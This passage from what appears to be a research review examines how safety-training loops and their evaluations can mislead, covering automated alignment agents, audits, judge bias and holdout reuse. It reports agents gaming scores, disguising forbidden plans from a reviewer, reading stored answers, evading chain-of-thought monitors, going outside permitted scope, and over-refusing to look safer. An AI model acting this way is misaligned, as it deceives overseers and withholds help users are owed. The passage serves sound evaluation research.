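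Other organisations have examined GPT-5.6 Sol, but not always for prompt injection. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested it on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same basic agent program. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity evaluation that began on 25 July. According to OpenAI, the institute found 19 events in which models went outside the permitted scope, two of which involved Sol. Both results concern what the model does on its own initiative while pursuing a task, so they aren't evidence for or against the claim that it resists injected instructions.

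TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the prompt-injection figures come from OpenAI's own evaluation framework and still need independent testing. The most informative test would evaluate both GPT-5.6 and an earlier GPT model, using an adaptive attacker and a grader that OpenAI did not build.

### A3 writes its own out-of-distribution test

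Anthropic's Automated Alignment Agent, or A3 (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), goes further than GPT-Red in combining the roles. It repairs a safety failure starting from a single example. A3 itself writes the training data, the validation data used to choose between versions, and the final test.

A3 first forms a hypothesis about why the example caused a failure. It then passes the hypothesis to *Bloom*, an evaluation framework that can generate many test queries for a chosen behaviour. A3 also makes a harmless counterpart to each harmful query to detect a model that has become too defensive. It studies the results and proposes new hypotheses, each changing at most two things about an earlier one.

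Next, the system sets aside the hypotheses that differ most from the rest as an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) set. Training and validation queries both come from the remaining hypotheses. OOD normally describes data unlike the training data, but here it describes new hypotheses that come from the same starting example as the others, and Bloom wrote the queries for all of them. On the ladder, the OOD set lies somewhere between new items and new datasets.

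An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set isn't necessarily harder than the validation set. In a test on *nesting jailbreaks*, which combine several simple tricks in one request, a model trained with a simpler method had a failure rate of 19% on the validation set and 12.7% on the OOD set.

Zhang and colleagues used A3 to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On A3's own out-of-distribution (OOD) set, the repaired model failed 5.3% of the time. The set was probably small. Ten rounds, with five or six hypotheses per round and 20 harmful queries per hypothesis, give about 1,100 harmful queries. If a tenth of those went into the OOD set, 5.3% would be about six failures.

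A3's training helped on a sycophancy benchmark that A3 didn't write, by Sharma and colleagues. The failure rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, a drop much larger than the reported uncertainty of about 2.5 points on each figure. Training the same model on an older set of sycophancy data made its score on this benchmark worse, and a home advantage for A3 can't explain that difference.

It would be a mistake to conclude from the remaining rates, 5.3% and 42.0%, that contamination by generator hid 37 points of failure. The two tests differ in several ways:

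- **Content.** A3's queries are mostly conversations in which a user rejects a correct factual answer. The outside benchmark has its own questions and may include kinds of sycophancy that A3 never tried to repair.
- **Grading.** Claude Sonnet 4 judged A3's tests, with instructions that stated whether each query was unsafe and what answer to expect. The outside benchmark has its own definition of failure.
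- **Starting point.** A final rate doesn't show how much training changed. If the original model had failed on half of A3's OOD queries, training would have removed 89% of its failures there, compared with 38% on the outside benchmark.

To measure the generator's effect, the researchers would need to change only the generator. They could have people, or a model unrelated to Bloom, write conversations in which a user rejects a correct answer, and then grade the models' responses with the same judge and instructions. If the repaired model failed noticeably more often on these conversations than on Bloom's, after adjusting for any difference in the original model's results on the two sets, that would be evidence of contamination by generator.

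### Hidden benchmarks and unselected audits

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, kept more of their tests away from the system that did the training. Their automated alignment researchers (AARs) are agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each tries to repair one of ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy or prompt injection, in a small open-weight model. An AAR reads earlier research, proposes a training method, trains the model for about 30 minutes, receives a score and tries again. Five AARs work in parallel on the same failure for up to 48 hours.

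Chen and colleagues used three layers of safety tests:

1. **Scored benchmarks.** Each AAR tries to improve on three to five public benchmarks. It knows their names and its scores, but never sees the test questions.
2. **A held-out benchmark.** The AAR's instructions never mention this one, and the operating system blocks access to its data. The researchers used it to choose among the highest-scoring methods.
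3. **Petri audits.** *Petri* is an open-source auditing tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and tries to provoke bad behaviour over one or more turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles.

The researchers did not use Petri scores to choose any method, so Petri served as an independent test of their choice in the main experiments. Its tester and grader were also new, because the AARs could not use data from larger models to train their targets. The separation was incomplete, since the AARs and the auditor were both Claude models. The held-out benchmarks vary more in how separate they are from the score used to choose methods. For prompt injection, the researchers used an unfamiliar dataset in which the model acts as an agent, but for power-seeking they used unseen games from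 a collection that was already part of the score.

For each scored benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

Raising a score from 40% to 70%, for example, achieves half of the possible 60-point gain. The AAR's overall score is the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks. If any benchmark ends at or below its starting level, the overall score is zero.

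The leading methods beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The methods selected for auditing also beat it under Petri in almost every case, and the gains also appeared on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is stronger evidence than A3's OOD result because results from several sources not used in training changed in the same direction.

### What one benchmark teaches

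Chen and colleagues also tested AARs that had only one benchmark to improve on. One team used a prompt-injection benchmark and achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on it. On two unseen prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method achieved 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative score means the model became worse.

Three more teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark. A typical AAR's best method achieved 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the possible improvement on its own benchmark, depending on the team. But when the researchers ran each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team had not worked on, the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

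These agents never saw a test question, so they couldn't have memorised any. Repeated scores from one source, their only feedback, were enough to lead them to methods that worked on little else. A loop with one tester may therefore fit the model to patterns in that tester's attacks, even when it never repeats an attack. The results also show that a broader set of benchmarks can make a score much more informative, although it doesn't replace a separate test.

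Another result suggests that even a varied score becomes less useful near the top. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different places in the ranking. The untrained model's Petri rating was 7.5 for deception and 8.7 for prompt injection.

| Place in the ranking by benchmark score | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
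| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Lower ratings are safer. Moving from the bottom of the ranking to the middle brought most of the benefit, and moving further up brought little or none. A Goodhart effect would produce this pattern, but the small models may have reached the limit of what 30 minutes of training can do. With four methods for each of two failures, Chen and colleagues leave the explanation open.

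### Agents that try to game the score

An automated researcher can also undermine an evaluation by cheating. Chen and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this, including Anthropic's April 2026 study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Its agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and they tried to game their own evaluation.

In the newer study, a monitor searched all 1,601 AAR trajectories, the records of what an agent thought and did for each proposed method. It found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. One described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed proposals. Some did more than one of these.

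None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt, and only one such attempt reached the top three in its ranking. It was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. The withheld data and the separate evaluator probably helped, because an agent that can't reach the test questions has fewer ways to cheat.

The 2.4% covers only detected cheating, so the true rate could be higher. Claude Sonnet 5 looked for suspicious passages, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed them after reading the whole trajectory. Since the AARs were also Claude Opus 4.8, the monitor and the agents could share blind spots about what counts as cheating. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder could overfit to withheld data or tamper with the scoring. People could better estimate how much the monitor missed by reading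 a random sample of the trajectories it cleared.

### When the audit becomes the score

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had twelve AARs spend a week repairing ten kinds of failure at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, while another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. This time the agents worked directly to improve the results of a Petri audit with 548 conversations, because running several benchmarks for every kind of failure would have taken too long.

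The score multiplies the share of the ten dimensions that improved by the geometric mean of those improvements. A method that achieves a fifth of the possible improvement on every dimension scores 20 out of 100, while one that perfects a single dimension and improves no others scores 10.

The average Petri rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one. But the agents had spent a week choosing methods by Petri's ratings, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The researchers report that they audited the submissions again, which helps remove lucky scores, but a second audit with the same tool still has the same style of attack and the same grading errors.

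The researchers did add checks, called gates, that could reject a method whatever its score:

- A word-counting rule rejected models that had started to produce nonsense.
- Capability tests rejected models that had lost other skills, such as arithmetic.
- The judge rated whether a model refused harmless requests or showed signs of knowing that it was under test.
- A comparison with the original model rejected methods that made any of the ten dimensions significantly worse.

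For the smaller model, these gates rejected the highest-scoring submission because the judge found that it refused harmless requests much more often than the original model. That submission scored 48.02, while the best one that passed scored 21.61. Of the 73 submissions rejected in that run, 69 failed this refusal check. Without the check, the agents would have made the model look safer mainly by making it less helpful.

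But the gates do not test whether the safety gains extend beyond Petri. The ratings for refusals and test awareness come from the same audit conversations as the score. The capability tests and the word-counting rule are separate from the audit, but they don't measure safety. The experiment set good limits on how agents could raise the score, but it had no independent safety test of the result.

The same gap affects the study's comparison between an AI-designed repair and Anthropic's full alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, again with Petri as the score. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and reached 65%, close to the 72% of the released model, which had gone through the full training. Sonnet 5 had therefore optimised the same score that was used to compare the two models. If Petri used Claude Sonnet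 4.6 as its auditor and judge, as in the main experiments, all the models involved were also Claude models. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten failures they studied and does not apply to alignment as a whole.

In the main experiments, the agents improved their scores on public benchmarks, and Petri provided the test. When Petri provides the score instead, the researchers could use the public benchmarks as the test, running them once on the winning model and the original after all choices are final. This would add little to a week-long search and would show whether the gains survive a change of tester and grader.

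## Checks from outside the loop

A team that spends a week raising a model's score on one audit needs a different check to find out whether the model has become safer. That check is independent of the loop to the extent that:

- training in the loop can't change it
- it doesn't make the same mistakes as the models in the loop
- its results don't flow back into training or into the choice between models.

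Most checks meet only some of these conditions. A frozen validator may meet only the first. Human graders tend to make different mistakes from the models. But once a developer has used their labels to correct the validator, as in Sarr's small held-out correction, the same labels can't show how accurate the corrected validator is. To do both, the developer needs two separate batches of labels.

### Outside verdicts and outside cases

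Verdicts from outside the loop can correct the validator when it misjudges an answer, and outside test cases can reveal weaknesses that the tester never tries to exploit. A developer who has only one of these checks can still badly underestimate harm.

In an invented example, the tester writes only attacks framed as stories, and 2% of the target's answers to them are harmful. Attacks written by people use other methods and draw harmful answers 20% of the time. The validator flags half of the harmful answers in each set and no safe ones. The table shows the harm rate that each combination would give.

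| Source of cases | Validator gives the verdicts | People give the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The tester | 1% | 2% |
| People outside the loop | 10% | 20% |

MART's annotators gave verdicts from outside the loop, but the prompts came from the same source as the training prompts. GPT-Red's test used human-written cases from outside the loop, though an automatic grader scored them.

### How many answers people need to check

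Suppose people check 300 randomly chosen answers that the validator passed and find no harmful ones. If a share p of all passed answers were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of passed answers are harmful. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked.

| Harmful answers found | Upper limit after 300 checks | Upper limit after 3,000 checks |
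|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

Comparing two versions of a target takes more work. People would need to grade about 2,300 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of harmful answers from 2% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level.

These limits apply only to the cases that the developer sampled from, so they don't cover attacks that the tester never wrote. The sample can also miss a rare kind of attack that the tester did write. If every answer to one kind of attack is harmful, but those answers make up only 0.5% of the passed answers, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of them. Developers should therefore draw a separate sample for each kind of attack that worries them. They also need new samples after each round, because the target's answers change.

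Human graders also miss harmful answers. If they miss one in five, finding none in 300 answers puts the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers at about 1.25% instead of 1%. Dietz and colleagues warn of a *rubber-stamp effect*, in which people trust a model's labels without examining them critically. Developers can reduce this risk by having people grade each answer before they see the validator's verdict.

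Human standards can also change between rounds. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on business decisions, notes that another group of evaluators would give different numbers. It adds that extending such a test to newer models gets harder as the organisation loses access to the original experts. A safety team can detect changes in human standards by having people relabel part of its fixed set.

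Developers should also check where "human" labels come from. In Wahi's code-quality test, senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 software directories, and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39. A judge adjusted to agree with the engineers matched 80% of the labels on those 15 directories, but 51.9% on the full set. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, though the change from human to model labels could also have contributed.

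### Combining human labels with the validator's verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small set of human labels to correct the average of a much larger set of automated verdicts. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the approach as accepting that the judge is biased and correcting for the bias, instead of trying to build a better judge. The estimate is

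judge's average on the large set − judge's average error on the labelled set.

Suppose a validator flags 3% of 10,000 answers as harmful. People then grade another 400 answers from the same source and find that 32 (8%) are harmful, while the validator flags 14 (3.5%). The validator's error on an answer is its score minus the human score, so its average error on the 400 answers is 3.5 − 8 = −4.5 percentage points. Subtracting this error from the original 3% gives a corrected harm rate of 3 − (−4.5) = 7.5%.

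The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.2% to 9.8%. People would have to label roughly 540 answers to get the same precision without the validator. The 10,000 automated verdicts therefore save only about 140 human labels in this example.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how large the saving can be. With the best weighting of the two sources and an unlimited number of automated verdicts, the variance of the estimate is

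Var(s) × (1 − ρ²) / n,

where s is the human score, n is the number of human labels, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. A correlation of 0.9 makes each human label worth about 5.3 labels. But when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge saves at most half of the labels.

Suppose a model and its judge each get 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently of each other. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so half of their disagreements are the judge's mistakes. Combining the judge's verdicts with human labels then gives the precision of only about 1.8 times as many human labels. In experiments on two public benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that judges saved more than half of the human labels only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

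The limit matters most when a target is already fairly safe. If 1% of its answers are harmful, a validator that is wrong on at least 1% of answers can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. Safety training can therefore make automated verdicts less useful for measurement even if the validator's overall accuracy stays the same.

A high rate of agreement with people doesn't guarantee a small bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge agreeing with people on a share r of answers can misstate the average score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Suppose a validator agrees with people on 95% of answers both before and after training. Before training, all its errors are false alarms, so it reports 15% harm when the true rate is 10%. After training, all its errors are missed harms, so it reports 8% when the true rate is 13%. The true rate has risen by 3 points, while the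 reported rate has fallen by 7.

### Corrections that go out of date

Another method measures the validator's error rates once and uses them to adjust later results. If the validator flags a share c of harmful answers, a share f of safe answers and a share m of all answers, the true harm rate is

(m − f) / (c − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such error rates to correct the final score from a frozen judge. The method is designed to stay reliable when the mix of cases changes. But the correction works only while the judge's error rates stay the same, and training the target against the judge tends to change them.

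In the earlier example with four kinds of answer, the validator caught 93% of harmful answers before training and never flagged a safe one. After three rounds, it flagged only 0.3% of answers. Correcting that figure with the error rates measured before training would give a harm rate of about 0.3%, although the true rate was 14.3%. Prediction-powered inference would avoid this mistake if people labelled a random sample of the new answers. Chen, Lu and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and derived conditions under which prediction-powered estimates are also more precise in large samples.

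An LLM judge can get worse when developers try to use fewer human labels by directly removing a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) gives an example from a collection of machine-written summaries, where people also tended to score longer summaries higher. Removing the judge's preference for length lowered its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. A safety validator might similarly favour long answers partly because careful guidance takes more words. Developers need human labels to tell how much of such a preference is a mistake.

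### Reusing a held-out test

Any held-out set becomes less reliable when a developer repeatedly uses it to choose between models. Suppose 20 versions of a target each fail 10% of the time, and the developer tests them all on 200 held-out cases. If their results vary independently, the best version will appear to fail about 6% of the time, but it would probably fail about 10% of new cases. With 2,000 held-out cases, the best version would still appear to fail about 8.7% of the time.

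The problem can get worse when each result influences the next choice. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random attributes for each example and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They split the data into a training set and a held-out set of 10,000 examples each.

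Their procedure kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label was strong enough in both the training and held-out sets and had the same direction in each. It then combined the 500 attributes with the strongest correlations in the training set. The resulting classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, because each attribute had matched the held-out labels slightly by chance and combining hundreds of them added these chance matches together.

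Dwork and colleagues propose a *reusable holdout*, which limits how much the developer learns from each test. Their method, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The developer submits a model or a measurement, and a program computes its average score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score. The developer learns only that the held-out score is similar.
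3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The threshold also contains some noise.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout kept the procedure from overfitting to the held-out set. In theory, the number of tests it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number of times it can report a large difference grows at most with the square of that size. The method in *The Generic Holdout* (2018) reveals even less about the held-out set, because it returns only yes or no.

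Neither method fits a safety loop perfectly. In Thresholdout, a large difference between the two scores counts as a sign of overfitting, but the scores would also differ if the tester had moved on to new attacks. A developer could reduce this problem by comparing the score on the held-out cases with the score on a fixed set from the same source, instead of the score on the tester's latest attacks.

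A simpler precaution is to keep the details of the held-out results away from the program that makes the changes. In Wahi's system, the models that diagnosed failures and rewrote instructions never saw the held-out cases or how the system failed on them. The coordinating program extracted only the overall pass rate. In the largest test suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi treats the similar gains as evidence that the improvement carried over, but the held-out gain amounts to only two more cases passed.

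Wahi also planted cases that no system could pass honestly, so that a perfect score would signal a leak. The idea came from an accident in which some early agents found stored copies of the answers and passed all 47 cases in a suite, including one whose expected answer was absurd. Without access to files, the same system passed 68.1% of the cases.

Developers can combine different kinds of held-out set:

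| Kind of set | How the developer uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Nobody runs it until the final version is ready | Its cases may be out of date by then |
| Rotated | New cases replace old ones at regular intervals | A score can change because the cases changed |
| Retired | The developer adds old cases to training or reruns them to detect forgetting | It no longer measures how well safety carries over to new cases |

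Keeping some test cases the same across two rotations makes the scores easier to compare. Repeated training against those shared cases would stop them from serving as an outside check, so they also need replacing eventually.

### When running the code decides

Some verdicts don't depend on anyone's judgement of a text. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, trained a tester to hide security weaknesses in software and a target to find them. Each role had a population of four versions of the same base model. One round works as follows:

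1. The tester edits a working application. Its instructions are either to hide a known kind of weakness or to make a harmless change of similar size.
2. A program builds the application, runs its tests and checks that the edit completes the assigned development task.
3. The program runs a real exploit in an isolated copy of the application. An edit counts as vulnerable only if the exploit works, and as safe only if it doesn't.
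4. The target reviews the edit. Its reward depends on whether it agrees with the result of running the code, and the tester's reward depends on misleading it.

The tester gets no reward for an edit that fails any of the checks, including code that only looks dangerous. When 600 edits were judged without running the code, 18.3% of those that no exploit could trigger were flagged, and 4.6% of those that an exploit could trigger were missed. A loop that relied on such verdicts would have rewarded the tester for some harmless edits.

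The trained target achieved a balanced accuracy of 87.0% on new edits to an application it had trained on. Balanced accuracy averages the share of vulnerable edits caught and the share of safe edits passed, so guessing gives 50%. On four unfamiliar applications, the target achieved 64.8%, compared with 59.3% for a model that had only supervised training and 60.4% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.8. The gain over supervised training shows that the method helped, but the 22-point drop on unfamiliar applications shows that reliable verdicts don't make up for a narrow range of training cases.

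Each exploit also confirms only the kind of weakness it was designed for, so an edit that introduces a different weakness can still count as safe. Pahwa and colleagues point out that neither the training reward nor the measurement covers weaknesses that take several steps or several separate edits to create. Running code prevents the validator from drifting, but people still have to write new exploits to extend what it can detect.

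The team used the same training method for jailbreaks, where no program can determine whether an answer is harmful. A frozen classifier supplied the training verdicts instead, and Pahwa and colleagues acknowledge that the system inherits the classifier's blind spots. The trained target, a filter that guards another model, lowered the attack success rate from 36.0% to 4.6%, as scored by a judge not used in training. Under Llama Guard 3, which also had no connection to the filter's supervised training data, the rate fell from 37.1% to 5.3%. The improvement was similar under both judges, but both are classifiers that could miss some of the same harm.

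### Records that an agent can't change

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) compared evaluators that read an agent's work with one that measured the work's effect. The agent edited a website to get more people to sign up. No model's weights changed, but an evaluator decided whether to keep each edit, as a validator might decide whether to accept a new version of a target.

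A program simulated the visitors and counted the sign-ups. It ran on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach, and the researchers tested this separation before every run. They used three evaluators:

- The agent's own report. The agent claimed an improvement every time, so this evaluator accepted every edit.
- A stronger model that read the website's full text, the changes and its own earlier verdicts.
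- The change in the number of simulated sign-ups.

Of 54 edits, 56% failed to increase sign-ups. The stronger model accepted nine of the 18 edits it judged, and four of those nine (44%) reduced sign-ups. It also rejected three of the eight edits that would have increased sign-ups. The evaluator that used the sign-up count never accepted a harmful edit, but this follows from its definition.

| Evaluator | Average sign-ups at the end |
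|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 76.7 |
| Stronger model reading the work | 86.7 |
| Count of sign-ups | 113.0 |

Park and Choi then gave the same evaluators a task with visible requirements, such as including an email field and using 40 to 80 words, and the stronger model made no mistakes. Its earlier errors therefore seem to have come from missing information rather than a general inability to judge. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' results for judges without source documents.

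The evidence is preliminary. Each evaluator had only three runs of six edits, and the "outside world" was a program with simulated users. The researchers also changed their definition of false progress during the study. The original definition counted only edits with no effect, and by that definition all three evaluators had a false-progress rate of zero on the main task.

An outside record can also have a Goodhart effect. If it measures the wrong quantity, even an accurate record can be a worse guide than a judge who understands the purpose. In one run, the agent removed the step that checked users' email addresses. This increased sign-ups, so the change counted as an improvement by that measure, but the stronger model flagged the change because the new sign-ups might not be genuine.

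### Harms that no program can confirm

Many safety questions can't be settled by an outcome such as an exploit or a count of sign-ups. A program can record whether a reader changed their mind after a conversation, but not whether the model persuaded them fairly. The model might have given good reasons or omitted the strongest evidence against its view.

Subtle deception is similarly hard to confirm. A developer can give a model a fact, such as a failed product test, and check whether it later denies the failure. This detects an outright lie about that fact, but not an accurate but misleading answer, such as one that praises the product's other test results without mentioning the failure. It also can't cover facts the developer doesn't know.

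In these areas, the true standard depends on human judgement. Graders can make better-informed judgements if developers give them the source documents, enough time and access to experts. Developers can also have several people grade the same answers independently and report how often the graders disagree. If careful graders often disagree, a single attack success rate looks more precise than it is.

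### Human attackers and outside evaluators

Human attackers can supply cases that an automated tester misses, and they can change their approach when a defence blocks them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using human attackers alongside automated methods based on reinforcement learning, gradients and search. They argue that stronger attacks can bypass such defences when adapted to each one.

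The design is useful for safety loops because human and automated attackers can expose different weaknesses. If only the human attacks succeed, the automated tester probably lacks variety. The human attackers may have needed more time or skill if only the automated attacks succeed.

An outside evaluator, such as a government institute or a non-profit, can supply both cases and verdicts. What it can establish depends largely on its access:

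| Access | What the evaluator can find out | What may remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether its own attacks work on the product that people use | Whether the model or a separate filter stopped an attack |
| The model without filters, plus saved earlier versions | Whether training made the model itself more resistant | Whether the test resembles the training data |
| Training data, verdicts and records of each round | Whether the loop trained on similar cases or used the test to choose a version | Anything missing from the developer's records |

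An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company but answers to an outside organisation, could have the widest access. But close contact with the developer can weaken the evaluator's independence. If the developer learns the evaluator's methods and trains against them, the next test will measure how well the model handles those methods. The evaluator can therefore keep some test cases and graders private.

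Control over publication matters too. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which didn't affect the tests but could have affected which results the public saw. A legally required audit could avoid this problem if the auditor had the right to publish its main findings. To be useful for a self-retraining loop, the law would also need to give the auditor access to training records and saved versions. Checking only that the company followed its written procedures wouldn't show whether the validator misses harm.

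### Keeping the chain of thought out of training

Developers can also preserve an independent source of evidence by not training on it. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A monitor that reads this text may detect a plan to mislead the user even when the answer looks harmless.

If a grader penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may stop planning to mislead, or it may stop writing the plan down. The monitor would flag less in either case, so both would look like progress. Park and Choi cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues as evidence that optimisation can teach an agent to get around such a monitor. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it does not give its graders access to the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, which removes the direct reward for hiding a plan.

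Some indirect pressure remains even when the monitor's results are kept out of the reward. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training on answers can change how the model reasons. Developers may also reject a version because the monitor found a problem, then release another that passed, which selects for models that pass the monitor. A monitor that is itself a model may also miss the same problems as the target.

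### When an outside check chooses the model

One objection is that any useful check must eventually affect a decision, and so becomes part of the loop. If a company tests ten versions of a model with human attackers and releases the one that resisted best, the attackers have helped to select the model. That version's score will probably overstate its resistance, even though it was not trained on any of the attacks.

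The objection is correct, but the size of the effect depends on how much the developer learns from the check. Dwork and colleagues proved that if everything the developer has learned from a held-out set fits into k bits, the chance of a misleading result on the next test is at most 2^k times the chance on a fresh set. Suppose a fresh set would have a one-in-a-million chance of making an unsafe model look safe. After ten yes-or-no answers from the held-out set, the limit is about one in a thousand. After 20, it exceeds 100% and is no longer useful.

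Detailed scores and lists of failures use up this protection much faster, and they may do little to help the search. In another test by Park and Choi, the agent learned only whether the evaluator had accepted each edit, not how many sign-ups the edit produced. It still averaged 110 sign-ups, close to the 113 with full information, though again in only three runs.

The mathematical limit covers only lucky results on a particular sample, not systematic errors in the check. If human graders consistently overlook a polite form of manipulation, choosing the version they like best will favour that manipulation, even if they see new cases every time. A company should therefore use one group of graders and cases to choose a version and a different group to measure the winner. If the winner fails and the company resumes training, the second group's results have also influenced the loop, so the next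 version will need a new final test.
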